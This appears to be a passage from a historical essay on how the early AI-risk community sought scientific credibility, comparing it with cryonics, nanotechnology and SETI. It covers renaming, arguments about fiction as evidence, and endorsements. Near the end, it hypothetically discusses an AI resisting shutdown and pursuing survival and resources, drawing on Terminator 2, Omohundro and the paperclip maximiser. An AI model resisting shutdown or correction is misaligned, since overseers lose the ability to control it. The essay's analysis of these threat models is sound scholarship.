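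In the 1960s the writer Robert Prehoda dismissed cryonics because almost every expert on slowed metabolism thought the damage from freezing could never be corrected. "Of course, these were the wrong experts to ask," Drexler replied. Perry thinks physicists, computer theorists and materials scientists would have been better choices. The point is reasonable, because a biologist who studies cells has no special knowledge of machines that might one day repair them. But remarks like Drexler's make enemies, and anyone who dislikes the experts' answer can use the same argument to ask for different experts.

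The existential risk community took Drexler seriously. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways the world might suddenly end puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, and Drexler later worked at FHI.

Chemists were more skeptical. Richard Smalley, who shared a 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, advocated nanotechnology but thought assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control a chemical reaction. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space, he wrote, and too sticky, because the atom they were moving would cling to them.

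Drexler and his colleagues replied that living cells already contain a molecular assembler. The ribosome builds proteins by following instructions, and neither the "fat fingers" problem nor the "sticky fingers" problem prevents it. This was a good answer to the claim that all such machines are impossible, but it did not establish that a general-purpose one would work, because the ribosome makes one class of molecule and works in water within a narrow range of temperatures. Steven Edwards, who wrote a book on the pioneers of nanotechnology, complained that Drexler, in his technical work, described a manipulator arm of 4,000,000 atoms without specifying which atoms or how to put them together.

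By the end of the exchange in 2003, Smalley had turned from the chemistry to the effect of Drexler's ideas on the public, writing, "You and people around you have scared our children."

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) recounts how the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler. The initiative sidelined his ideas in favour of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology. Drexler's version is now called "molecular nanotechnology". The established scientists liked the original name and kept it, whereas newcomers to a field often drop a name to escape its reputation.

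### Muehlhauser's diagnosis

Luke Muehlhauser had run the Singularity Institute before he joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder that wanted to know how young fields grow. He chose his case studies partly because good histories of them were available and partly because they resembled AI risk research as the funder saw it in mid-2016. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology were his examples of failure. Neither field had attracted much money or scientific attention, and cryonics companies had frozen only about 250 people since the 1960s.

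Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology wrote for a broad public before they did much technical work. The press covered them heavily, which irritated scientists who thought their own "real" work deserved the attention more. Some of these scientists also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in large sums of money. The advocates made things worse by disparaging cryobiology and chemistry, where they might otherwise have found recruits and research funds. Cryobiologists and chemists then did what Muehlhauser calls "boundary work" to keep them out.

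He was "very uncertain" whether any of this made much difference. He looked into these two cases quickly, and his list of the cryobiologists' measures comes mostly from Darwin, who he says may be biased. His account of nanotechnology draws partly on conversations with early advocates for which he had no publishable notes. He also acknowledged that the slow growth might be entirely due to the doubtful feasibility of reviving corpses and building assemblers.

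This last caveat could undermine the whole diagnosis, because scientists are unlikely to join a field whose central promise looks impossible to them, however polite its advocates are. Customers may also have stayed away for their own reasons. In 2012 a director of the Cryonics Society of Canada told *CMAJ*, a Canadian medical journal, that people tend to accept ageing and death as natural. Another supporter thought people did not believe cryonics was valid science.

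The order of events supports only half of the diagnosis. The publicity did come before the exclusion, since Ettinger's book appeared in 1964 and the first freezing took place in 1967. But Darwin says that cryonicists answered criticism mildly until the mid-1970s and became aggressive only in the mid-1980s, after the bylaw. If he is right, their rudeness was more a result of the exclusion than a cause of it. Darwin had good reason to remember it that way, however, and by 1991 he was rude himself, calling cryobiology "a drab, overspecialized discipline".

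Muehlhauser's advice would be easier to trust if he had compared these fields with an equally strange one whose researchers did their technical work first and stayed on good terms with those in neighbouring fields, a description SETI comes close to fitting.

### SETI and the flying saucers

In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at two Sun-like stars and listened for signals that nature would not produce. He and his colleagues planned carefully for false alarms. The National Academy of Sciences hosted an early meeting on the subject, and SETI scientists worked with NASA on new telescopes. These scientists were already astronomers, so they did not have to struggle for acceptance in the field.

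In *Alien life is no joke*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank blames SETI's later troubles on UFOs. In June 1947 an amateur pilot reported nine objects flying near Mount Rainier and said they moved like a saucer skipping across water. He described the objects as crescent-shaped, but reporters garbled his description, and within six months more than 140 American newspapers had run the flying saucer story. Hoaxes, conspiracy theories and bestsellers about crashed spacecraft followed over the next few decades, so scientists who asked for public money to look for aliens were asking people who had heard these stories.

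Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave a mock prize, the Golden Fleece, to projects he considered a waste of taxpayers' money. In 1978 he gave it to NASA's small SETI programme, and he got his colleagues to block new funding. Carl Sagan, by then a famous astronomer, went to see Proxmire, who relented, and the ban ended in 1983.

In 1990 NASA tried to increase its spending on SETI from $4 million to $12 million for a new search at microwave frequencies. Congressman Silvio Conte said that nobody needed to spend millions looking for "these rascally creatures" when a tabloid cost 75 cents. NASA eventually got the money, and named the project the High Resolution Microwave Survey to avoid more ridicule. But Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada still found out about it, and in 1993 he sponsored the amendment that cancelled it, announcing the end of "Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense".

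SETI continued with private money, but Frank says there was too little to buy much time on large telescopes, and that most of the sky remains unsearched as a result.

The jokes show that politicians easily connected SETI with tabloids, but not that Congress would otherwise have paid for it. Frank himself says that Proxmire picked on small science projects because they could not fight back, and Proxmire had given his first Golden Fleece, in 1975, to a study of why people fall in love. Frank also has a stake in the answer, because he leads the group that received NASA's first grant to look for signs of technology on planets around other stars. When he contrasts scientists' standards of evidence with those of UFO enthusiasts, he is doing boundary-work for his own field, though he may be right about the standards.

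The website Daily Grail, replying to the essay, called UFOs only the "supposed primary reason" for SETI's treatment. Some eminent scientists opposed SETI for reasons unrelated to UFOs. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought it was hopeless. He argued that only one of the billions of species that have lived on Earth has built a radio telescope, so evolution must very rarely produce such a species. Sagan, who debated him in the 1990s, answered that there were a great many planets and that nobody could know without looking.

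Mayr's argument was serious enough that a government could reasonably have refused to fund SETI because of it, but Conte and Bryan do not seem to have relied on it. In Congress, the association with UFOs probably did more damage, because it let a politician attack the programme in one sentence. Among scientists, who decide on jobs and telescope time, opposition from someone like Mayr may well have mattered more than tabloid coverage.

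SETI fits Muehlhauser's diagnosis poorly. Its founders began with an experiment and had friends in NASA and the National Academy, yet it lost its public funding twice. Technical work may persuade scientists in neighbouring fields but do little to persuade politicians. SETI did benefit from having a respected scientist who could get a meeting with a senator.

### Whether a new name helped

The name "High Resolution Microwave Survey" was accurate, but it did not hide the project's purpose for long. Anyone who asked what the survey was for would soon learn that it was still a search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

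A later name, "technosignatures", has been more successful. Many researchers now use it for any sign of technology on another world, such as industrial gases in a planet's atmosphere. In 2019 NASA gave Frank and his colleagues its first grant to study such signs.

By then astronomy had changed. In 1995 astronomers announced that they had found a planet orbiting another star, and they now know that almost every star has planets. They can work out which of these might have liquid water and identify chemicals in a planet's atmosphere from the starlight that passes through it. Soon after the 1995 discovery, scientists thought they had found fossils in a meteorite from Mars. They no longer accept this, but at the time it led President Clinton to direct NASA to look for life on Mars. NASA began to spend a lot of money on astrobiology, the study of life beyond Earth.

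The test that worked for Tyndall and Combe, whether the method changed or only the description, separates the two names fairly well. NASA renamed its search in 1993. Researchers in 2019 had a new way of searching, because the techniques that can detect gases made by living things can also detect gases made by factories. The discoveries therefore explain the revival better than the new name does.

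Funding for astrobiology began in the 1990s, but the first grant for technosignatures came more than twenty years later. In the meantime, NASA funded searches for alien microbes but not for alien technology, which suggests that the ridicule lasted well after the science had improved. The new term "technosignatures" may have helped in the end, because it sounds like "biosignatures", which NASA was already funding. Frank says there are still only a handful of technosignature grants.

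The existential risk community took part in a similar renaming. Around 2000 the neuroscientist Randal Koene suggested "whole brain emulation" as a more technical term for mind uploading, the copying of a brain's workings into a computer. FHI held a workshop on the subject in 2007. The next year Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap that divided the job into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model and running the model. A profile of Koene in *Cryonics* credits the roadmap with giving the field some credence. Oxford's name presumably helped, but the roadmap also broke a science fiction idea into steps that a sceptical neuroscientist could criticise one by one.

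### How AI risk research compared in 2010

The Singularity Institute in 2010 had much in common with Muehlhauser's two cases of failure. It had a popular conference and a popular blog but few technical results, and Yudkowsky was often dismissive of academic AI research. Its supporters could also say, as Drexler had, that the sceptics were experts in the wrong field, although nobody was an expert on superintelligence, which was a reason to trust everyone less, including the Institute. FHI fitted the pattern less well because it had published in journals from the start.

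AI researchers were less hostile to the community than the Society for Cryobiology had been to cryonicists. Even the sceptical AAAI panel wanted some related research, and FHI's members were later able to publish at AI conferences. The community's position was closer to that of cryonicists in the late 1960s, when some cryobiologists were sceptical of cryonics but others would still talk to its advocates. The community also had no scandal like Chatsworth in its past, and although it asked donors for money, it did not sell an unproven procedure to dying people.

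Another of Muehlhauser's cases suggests a further reason for the milder reception. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers and theologians took over medical ethics from doctors and called it bioethics, with perhaps $10–20 million from philanthropists and other early funders. Muehlhauser thinks they succeeded largely because doctors had neglected the subject. AI researchers had similarly neglected the long-term dangers of their work, so philosophers who studied those dangers were not competing for anyone's job. Cryonicists, by contrast, had entered a field where cryobiologists already worked. But many doctors resented the bioethicists, who tended to be more cautious than doctors about new medical techniques, and AI researchers could resent the existential risk community for the same reason.

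They could also complain, as Smalley had, that the warnings frightened people. Cryonicists promised a second life and Drexler promised abundance, although he also warned of dangers. By 2010, however, the Singularity Institute was mostly telling AI researchers that their success might kill everyone. Scientists can fairly easily ignore implausible promises from a neighbouring field, but implausible accusations are more irritating, especially when journalists repeat them.

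Like SETI, the existential risk community worked on a subject that sounded like popular fiction, in its case killer robots rather than flying saucers. Ridicule was less of a threat to its funding, which came mostly from private donors, whose gifts a senator could not cancel. But its evidence was weaker. Drake could say in advance what sort of signal would count as a discovery, and other astronomers could check by pointing their own telescopes at the same star. In 2010 it was much harder to say what observation, short of a disaster, ought to convince a sceptic that superintelligent machines were dangerous. SETI's supporters could also ask to be judged on their instruments and methods whenever someone mentioned little green men. Existential risk researchers had only their arguments to show, and many people thought they recognised those arguments from films.

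## Telling AI risk apart from science fiction

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The existential risk community needed a reply, and it also wanted to avoid confusion with futurists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who drew curves of technological progress and used them to predict when advances would come. Some members argued that films were no guide to the future, and some wanted their organisations to have duller names.

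### The case against fictional evidence

According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. He made the full argument in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

Yudkowsky begins by saying that a novelist has to entertain people, and the most likely futures may not be entertaining. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat the robots.

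Yudkowsky thinks that imagining the same future with fewer heroes isn't enough to correct for this, because a story has to follow one course of events. A forecaster can spread probability over several outcomes, or say "I don't know". To show what would happen if novelists did the same, he describes a hero who creeps into an alien spacecraft with a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45%).

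Each detail a writer invents makes a story less likely to come true, but a short title such as *The Matrix* hides how many details there are. Yudkowsky measures this detail in bits. One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the future in *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ such possibilities, it takes 98 bits of evidence to narrow them to four, and only a few more to be nearly certain which of the four is right. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to find the possibilities that deserve attention, and people who start by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true have skipped that step. The 100 bits are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the detail in a film.

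The rest of the argument is about psychology. Few people who saw the *Terminator* films took them as a prediction and hid in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But when Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that somebody built a very clever machine, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet and set a precedent. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* A conversation that starts this way tends to be about who would win a war between people and robots, rather than how many different kinds of mind an engineer could build.

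Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone once cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to argue that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional person.

The logical part of this argument is hard to fault, because a nuclear war in a screenplay is not evidence about computers. The rule also helps the community, since a film about a danger does not make the danger less likely. The AAAI panel may have been right that the public's fears came from novels and movies, but that was not evidence that the fears were wrong.

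The psychological argument is weaker. Yudkowsky mentions research in which glimpsing a single word changed people's probability estimates, but his suggestion that a two-hour film must have a much larger effect is a guess. The essay also gives no reason to expect dangerous machines, so readers who agreed to disregard *The Terminator* would need to find one elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

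In September 2007, a few weeks before that essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) tried to separate the Institute's argument from other people's predictions. Yudkowsky thought the word "Singularity" covered three different ideas, each with a modest and a strong version.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than people expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict roughly when AI will arrive | Ray Kurzweil |
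| Event Horizon | Minds cleverer than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything after that point | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Cleverer minds can design minds that are cleverer still | Each improvement sets off more than one other, as in a nuclear chain reaction | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Although the modest claims support one another, the strong ones conflict. Extending today's trend in computer power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, means predicting what Vinge says nobody can predict. It also assumes a steady pace at the point where Good's argument implies a sudden jump.

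Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning, which people invented after reading "a blog post about a newspaper article". He called it "Apocalyptism", the idea that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified "huge nerd thing" to happen. He wanted a school of thought to have premises and a conclusion, so he also rejected a definition the Extropians had used, the moment when technology develops fastest, because nothing followed from it.

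These distinctions were useful because a critic who showed that Kurzweil's curves were wrong would not have refuted Good's argument. But in drawing them, Yudkowsky was distancing himself from the theory that was more testable by Popper's standard. Kurzweil's school made predictions with dates, which anyone could check, while the Institute refused to give a date for human-level AI. Refusing was probably more honest, given how little anyone knew.

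The Institute also kept working with Kurzweil. It launched the Singularity Summit with him in 2006 and for some years listed him as a board member. A commenter under *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a LessWrong post about the organisations with "Singularity" in their names, looked at the minutes and concluded that for most of that time Kurzweil did not know he was on the board. Yudkowsky credited the word "Singularity" to Vinge, a science fiction novelist.

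### From malice to competence

By 2015 famous people were repeating the community's warnings, and newspapers were illustrating the warnings with armed robots. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* cites the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" as the kind that makes AI researchers roll their eyes. The institute thinks such articles combine three mistakes by suggesting that the machines will be conscious, that they will be evil and that they will be robots.

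It answers each one separately. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it has feelings. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing. A superintelligent machine would not need a body, because with an internet connection it could make money and pay people to do things for it.

The institute fears a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Such a machine could do harm without malice, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam can flood an ants' nest without hating the ants. Hawking, who sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, used the same example when he answered questions on Reddit in October 2015, writing that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, republished the answers for it in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*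 (Tegmark, 2015).

This answer required no change to the theory. In Bostrom's 2002 example, the machine turns the solar system into a calculator without malice toward anyone. The institute was therefore correcting a misreading rather than replacing an embarrassing claim with a milder one.

Separating AI risk from science fiction made people sound closer to agreement than they were. Hawking was replying to a teacher of AI whose classes always ended up having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher told students that the real danger was that AI, like any complicated program, may do something unexpected in an unusual case. Hawking's reply began, "You're right." But in another answer he said that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and to acquire resources, whatever its goal was, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.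 A programmer could accept the teacher's point about software and still doubt that AI would develop these drives.

The Future of Life Institute still warned about killer robots. Its *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes two ways in which AI could be dangerous. In one, a machine does something useful by a destructive method, like an obedient car that rushes to the airport so fast that its passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The other is autonomous weapons, which the institute calls "slaughterbots" and "killer robots". These dangers differ because somebody has to program a weapon to kill. But the institute tells readers to stop imagining armed robots on the same web page where it says that armed robots already exist.

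Journalists kept using the old pictures. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* put a picture of a robot arm above an interview with the institute's co-founder. In January 2015 the institute published a mild open letter on research priorities, and CNET and the BBC reported it as a warning of doom. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused both outlets of lying. Selman, who had worked on the letter, told the magazine that a machine takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Then Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, and the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The headlines about the letter were crude, but the reporters had noticed an interest that the institute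 did have.

### "Bland but respectable"

Bostrom had tried to improve the reputation of transhumanism before he wrote about existential risk. In early 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, gives two reasons. One was to give a home to transhumanists of every political view, since the Extropians had leaned towards libertarianism. The other was to develop a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism", free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings.

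The founders also published a declaration of principles and a long list of questions and answers, and more than fifty people commented on the drafts. Bostrom was willing to criticise his own side. He wrote that the quality of postings to transhumanist mailing lists had been varied, "putting it mildly". The futurist FM-2030 had counted plastic surgery and a globetrotting life among the signs of an emerging "transhuman", and Bostrom made fun of him for never explaining why such things brought anybody closer to posthumanity.

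Bostrom wanted to separate respectable transhumanists from embarrassing ones, but not existential risk from transhumanism. In the same history, he describes reducing existential risks as a central preoccupation of some transhumanists, including Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself. This link would not have reassured sceptics who disliked the whole movement.

"Global catastrophic risk" was a plainer term than "existential risk", and Bostrom used it in the title of a book he co-edited in 2008. It is also broader, because it includes disasters that would kill many millions of people but leave the survivors able to recover, which Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes. The broader subject gave specialists in pandemics or volcanoes a reason to contribute without accepting any claims about posthumanity. That may have helped the field's reputation, but the difference in meaning is enough to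 explain why both terms exist.

The Singularity Institute's name caused more trouble. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, one sympathiser recalls being embarrassed to mention the organisation because the word "Singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners.

In 2012 the Singularity Institute asked LessWrong's readers for new names in a post titled *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. The post described a possible supporter who had sent the Institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", stopped reading and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary did not mention. After Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller, most people understood the word in his sense.

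The post suggested names including the Center for AI Safety and the I. J. Good Institute. One reader proposed CRISIS, for "Catastrophic Risks in Self Improving Software". Another thought this sounded like something out of Hollywood and wrote, "I'd prefer bland but respectable." A third wanted a name that donors and employees could boast about to friends and family at dinner parties. Someone also suggested Cyberdyne Systems, the company that builds the murderous computer in *The Terminator*. Another reader pointed out that a Japanese maker of robotic exoskeletons had already taken that name.

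Not everyone wanted the Institute to change its name. One reader pointed out that the old name attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas, and another that the evidence for changing it was "mere anecdote". The most hostile commenter called the Institute a crackpot organisation and said that its name was a useful warning to the public. This commenter argued that an honest organisation changes its plans first and then finds a name to fit them, whereas the Institute was studying people's reactions to words to find a name that would bring in more donations. Other readers asked a moderator to step in, but one of them admitted that the comments made sense despite their tone, because an organisation looks suspicious when it replaces its name with a euphemism.

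The Institute became MIRI in January 2013, officially to avoid confusion with Singularity University rather than out of embarrassment. The university, which Kurzweil had helped to found in 2008, taught people about new technology and had bought the Singularity Summit in December 2012. MIRI said in its announcement that it had agreed to change its name as part of the deal. The names did cause confusion. According to *The Singularity Wars*, graduates of the university would say "I was at Singularity last week", as someone else might say "I was at Harvard".

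The 2012 post partly supports the official account. It said that the Institute would almost certainly keep its name for another year, so the sale probably decided the timing. But it also shows that the Institute was already worried about the word before the sale. Reputation clearly influenced the choice of the new name. In the Institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and the Institute chose a name as general as "Stanford AI Laboratory". *The Singularity Wars* also approved of the change because "artificial intelligence" had been a taboo phrase in the software industry since the field's collapse in the early 1990s, so the Institute had dropped "two taboo words at once".

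NASA had given its search for aliens a bland name without changing what it was looking for. MIRI also kept its mission, but it changed its activities. To concentrate on research, it had sold its conference, and it had passed its courses on clear thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. The hostile commenter's two kinds of renaming both fit MIRI's case, since it had new plans and had also studied how people would react.

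### The same claim in 1996 and 2013

The community's writing also changed, and Yudkowsky's work shows how far the change went beyond style. In 1996, as a teenager, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" online. People were still reading it nine years later, when Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied its opening onto a blog about online communities. Papworth was certain that the two were connected but unsure how.

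Yudkowsky asked what happens to the doubling of computer speed every two years "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". If each doubling takes two years of research, the AIs finish the first in two years. They then run twice as fast on the new chips, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so computer speed would become infinite within four years.

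The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumptions that every doubling needs the same amount of thought and that nothing else slows the work down. In real factories, engineers also have to wait for machines and materials.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers on their desks. He expected the doubling time to change from eighteen months to nineteen with the slower computers or seventeen with the faster ones, because computing power was not what limited the engineers. This does not contradict his 1996 essay, since an engineer who uses a computer is different from one who runs on a computer, but he had not discussed limits of this kind then.

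Yudkowsky returned to the claim in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that starts from Good's 1965 paper and runs to almost ninety pages before the references. The unknown is now the return on what he calls "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Growth explodes if each improvement makes possible more than one other of similar size, and dies away if it makes possible fewer. Yudkowsky looks for clues in human evolution and the growth of civilisation, discusses what researchers could realistically hope to find out, and ends by calling the subject "An Open Problem".

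Some of these changes were only in presentation, since headings and references do not make a claim true, but the method changed too. The 2013 report treated the crucial quantity, which the 1996 essay had taken for granted, as something to estimate. That gave critics a specific number to argue about. The report still contained no experiment, and the Institute published it itself, so no outside referee had to approve it.

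Yudkowsky was also open about having changed his mind, and on his website he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes most of his least academic work. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, an early web text, he had described a believer in the Singularity as its "advocate, agent, defender, and friend" and called such people its "partisans". Researchers later told MIRI that they disliked partisanship in a name.

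Early AI risk research never fully separated itself from science fiction. The volume that collects the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion also reprints the 2013 report. Its postscript includes two blog posts, "We Agree: Get Froze" and "You Only Live Twice", in which both men recommend cryonics. Including these posts shows that credibility was not the editor's only concern.

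### The paperclip maximiser

In a 2003 essay, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose main goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. This "paperclip maximiser" became the community's favourite illustration. Both it and *The Terminator* are fictional, so it is fair to ask why the first counts as an argument and the second as a fallacy.

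A commenter on Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky, says the two examples differ because a serious analyst tries to find out what could happen, while a storyteller looks for a "weakly plausible setting" that will entertain people. This distinction describes the two authors' purposes well enough, but a philosopher with serious purposes can still invent a misleading case.

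A useful way to distinguish a thought experiment from a story used as evidence is to look at what the conclusion depends on. In a thought experiment, the author states some assumptions and asks what follows from them, so the incidental details can change without affecting the result. Bostrom's paperclip-making machine could make staples or calculate digits of pi instead, and people would still be in its way, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more material. Someone who uses a story as evidence relies on the events themselves. A person who expects a war with robots only because a film showed one would have no reason to expect it if the scriptwriter had written a different ending.

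By this standard the paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. It is meant as a counterexample to the claim that a really intelligent machine would be bound to see that paperclips don't matter. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute that claim, although its defenders can reply that this one isn't coherent. The thought experiment cannot show that engineers are likely to build such a machine, or that the machine could take over the planet, because Bostrom assumes both the goal and the power. Anyone who cites the paperclips as a reason to expect disaster is generalising from fictional evidence.

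Dai argued that fiction can provide insight even when it provides no evidence. People overlook most possibilities, and a novel can bring one to their attention. A perfect reasoner would have no use for stories, because it would already have thought of every possibility and given each the right probability. Dai credited several important ideas to one 1992 work of fiction. A commenter on *Learning from counterfactuals*, a later post on the same theme, saw no problem with fictional evidence as long as people remember what it is evidence of. Yudkowsky had similarly allowed that a novelist's choices might reveal a little about what the novelist expects.

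Dai and Yudkowsky agree that most of the work is finding the right possibility, but they disagree about whether stories help. If novelists who know some science pick out real possibilities more often than chance, then reading them saves effort, and Vinge's influence on the community suggests this sometimes happens. But stories also draw attention away from duller possibilities, and someone who has just learned an idea from a gripping novel will have trouble judging how likely it is.

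*Terminator 2* itself is a hard case. In the film, the operators of a military computer network try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute warns of something very similar, a superintelligent machine that runs a huge project to alter the climate and treats people's attempts to stop it as "a threat to be met". One of Dai's commenters learned from the film's shape-shifting assassin what an efficient pursuer of goals might be like, but noticed that a real one would have shot the hero on sight or sent a bomb.

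So the events in the film and in the warning are nearly the same, but they happen for different reasons. In the film, they happen because the writers needed a war. The institute can appeal to Omohundro's point that a machine cannot finish its project once somebody has switched it off, which holds even if the project is making paperclips. The warning also assumes that the machine understands people may switch it off, that it can prevent them, and that its designers failed to make it accept being stopped. In 2015, nobody could learn from a story how likely these assumptions were to hold. To find out, researchers would have to build more capable machines and see what they did when somebody tried to turn them off.

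## Seeking authority: universities, endorsements and open letters

A duller name might stop people from laughing at the existential risk community, but it gave them no reason to listen, so some members sought help from respected people and institutions.

### A counterweight at Cambridge

In spring 2012 Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn were planning the centre that became CSER. Price remarked to Rees that some of the subjects they wanted it to study had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said that this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be neglected only because of that reputation. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls that the founders wanted CSER to act as a "reputational counterweight", using the names of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to move neglected subjects away from the fringe.

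Price adds that this would help to determine which risks needed attention and which ones people could safely ignore. But CSER's reputation would add credibility to every risk it studied before its researchers knew whether the risk was serious, so the plan depended on their willingness to drop those that turned out to be harmless.

In a grant application that the Templeton World Charity Foundation approved in 2015, the founders acknowledged that history offers "far more examples of fringe proposals that were not vindicated". They argued that science usually sorts good ideas from bad ones eventually, but that a long delay could be disastrous if a good idea was a warning.

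One of that project's five parts was about reputation in science, and Price has a theory in this area about why evidence goes unexamined. In 2017 CSER held a workshop at which researchers on AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion discussed their own troubles with reputation. Its decision to put AI risk on the same programme as cold fusion suggests that CSER cared about more than looking respectable.

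FHI had been able to use Oxford's name since 2005. In July 2012 Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote that FHI "can bring credibility to existential risk reduction" because it was part of the university. Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) also quotes Bostrom on the advantage of having one organisation inside academia and one outside. Bostrom thought that a university institute could more easily attract young researchers and get a hearing from policymakers and the media, while the Singularity Institute could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds and run something like LessWrong.

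The two organisations worked closely together, so some of Oxford's credibility reached people whom Oxford had not chosen. FHI also hired Daniel Dewey in 2012, when he was a research associate of the Singularity Institute. A guest list for a 2015 conference describes him as an Oxford research fellow who had previously been at Google, Intel and Carnegie Mellon University, and does not mention the Institute. The omission may mean nothing, since short biographies leave out a lot, but few readers would have guessed the connection.

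A post at Oxford shows that the university thought someone was a competent researcher, but not that it agrees with that person's conclusions. The university can also withdraw its support. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring or raising money in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

### What an endorsement can show

People who can't judge an argument for themselves often ask which experts accept it. This is a sensible thing to do, but it relies on three assumptions:

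- **Expertise:** the endorsers know something that bears on whether the claim is true.
- **Independence:** they judged the claim separately, instead of following one another or serving a common interest.
- **Shared meaning:** they all had that claim in mind when they gave their support.

If all of these hold, widespread agreement would be surprising unless there were something in the claim.

The independence of endorsements matters more than people tend to expect. If an expert is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, one endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, and ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of the ten experts simply followed the first, the odds only double, although the list of names looks the same.

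A missing endorsement can also be evidence, but an outsider can learn very little from it if the experts have never considered the claim. Karnofsky spent several years trying to work out whether the experts who had not endorsed the Singularity Institute's claims had considered them.

### Karnofsky asks for endorsements

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Singularity Institute for GiveWell. He already agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that the Institute's work would help. Because he knew so little about AI, he gave his own intuitions little weight and looked at how better-qualified people had reacted. The famous ones mostly ignored the Institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally tended to disagree with them. Many impressive people had spoken at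 the Singularity Summit, but few had explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

The Institute's representatives named two supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and Tallinn. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the Institute had raised in the past year. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal, had found nobody, and had become a donor. Karnofsky had not known about this and said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

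Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy. He reasoned that people with rare insight should be able to produce something others would recognise as impressive, and that trying to do so would make them answerable to something besides their own intuitions.

The Institute was already working on this. Its representatives listed "getting published in order to improve our prestige" among its main activities, and one of its leaders wanted to set up a panel of well-known experts to assess the scientific literature on subjects like nutrition. The panel would have been useful in itself and also shown that the Institute was good at making sense of difficult questions.

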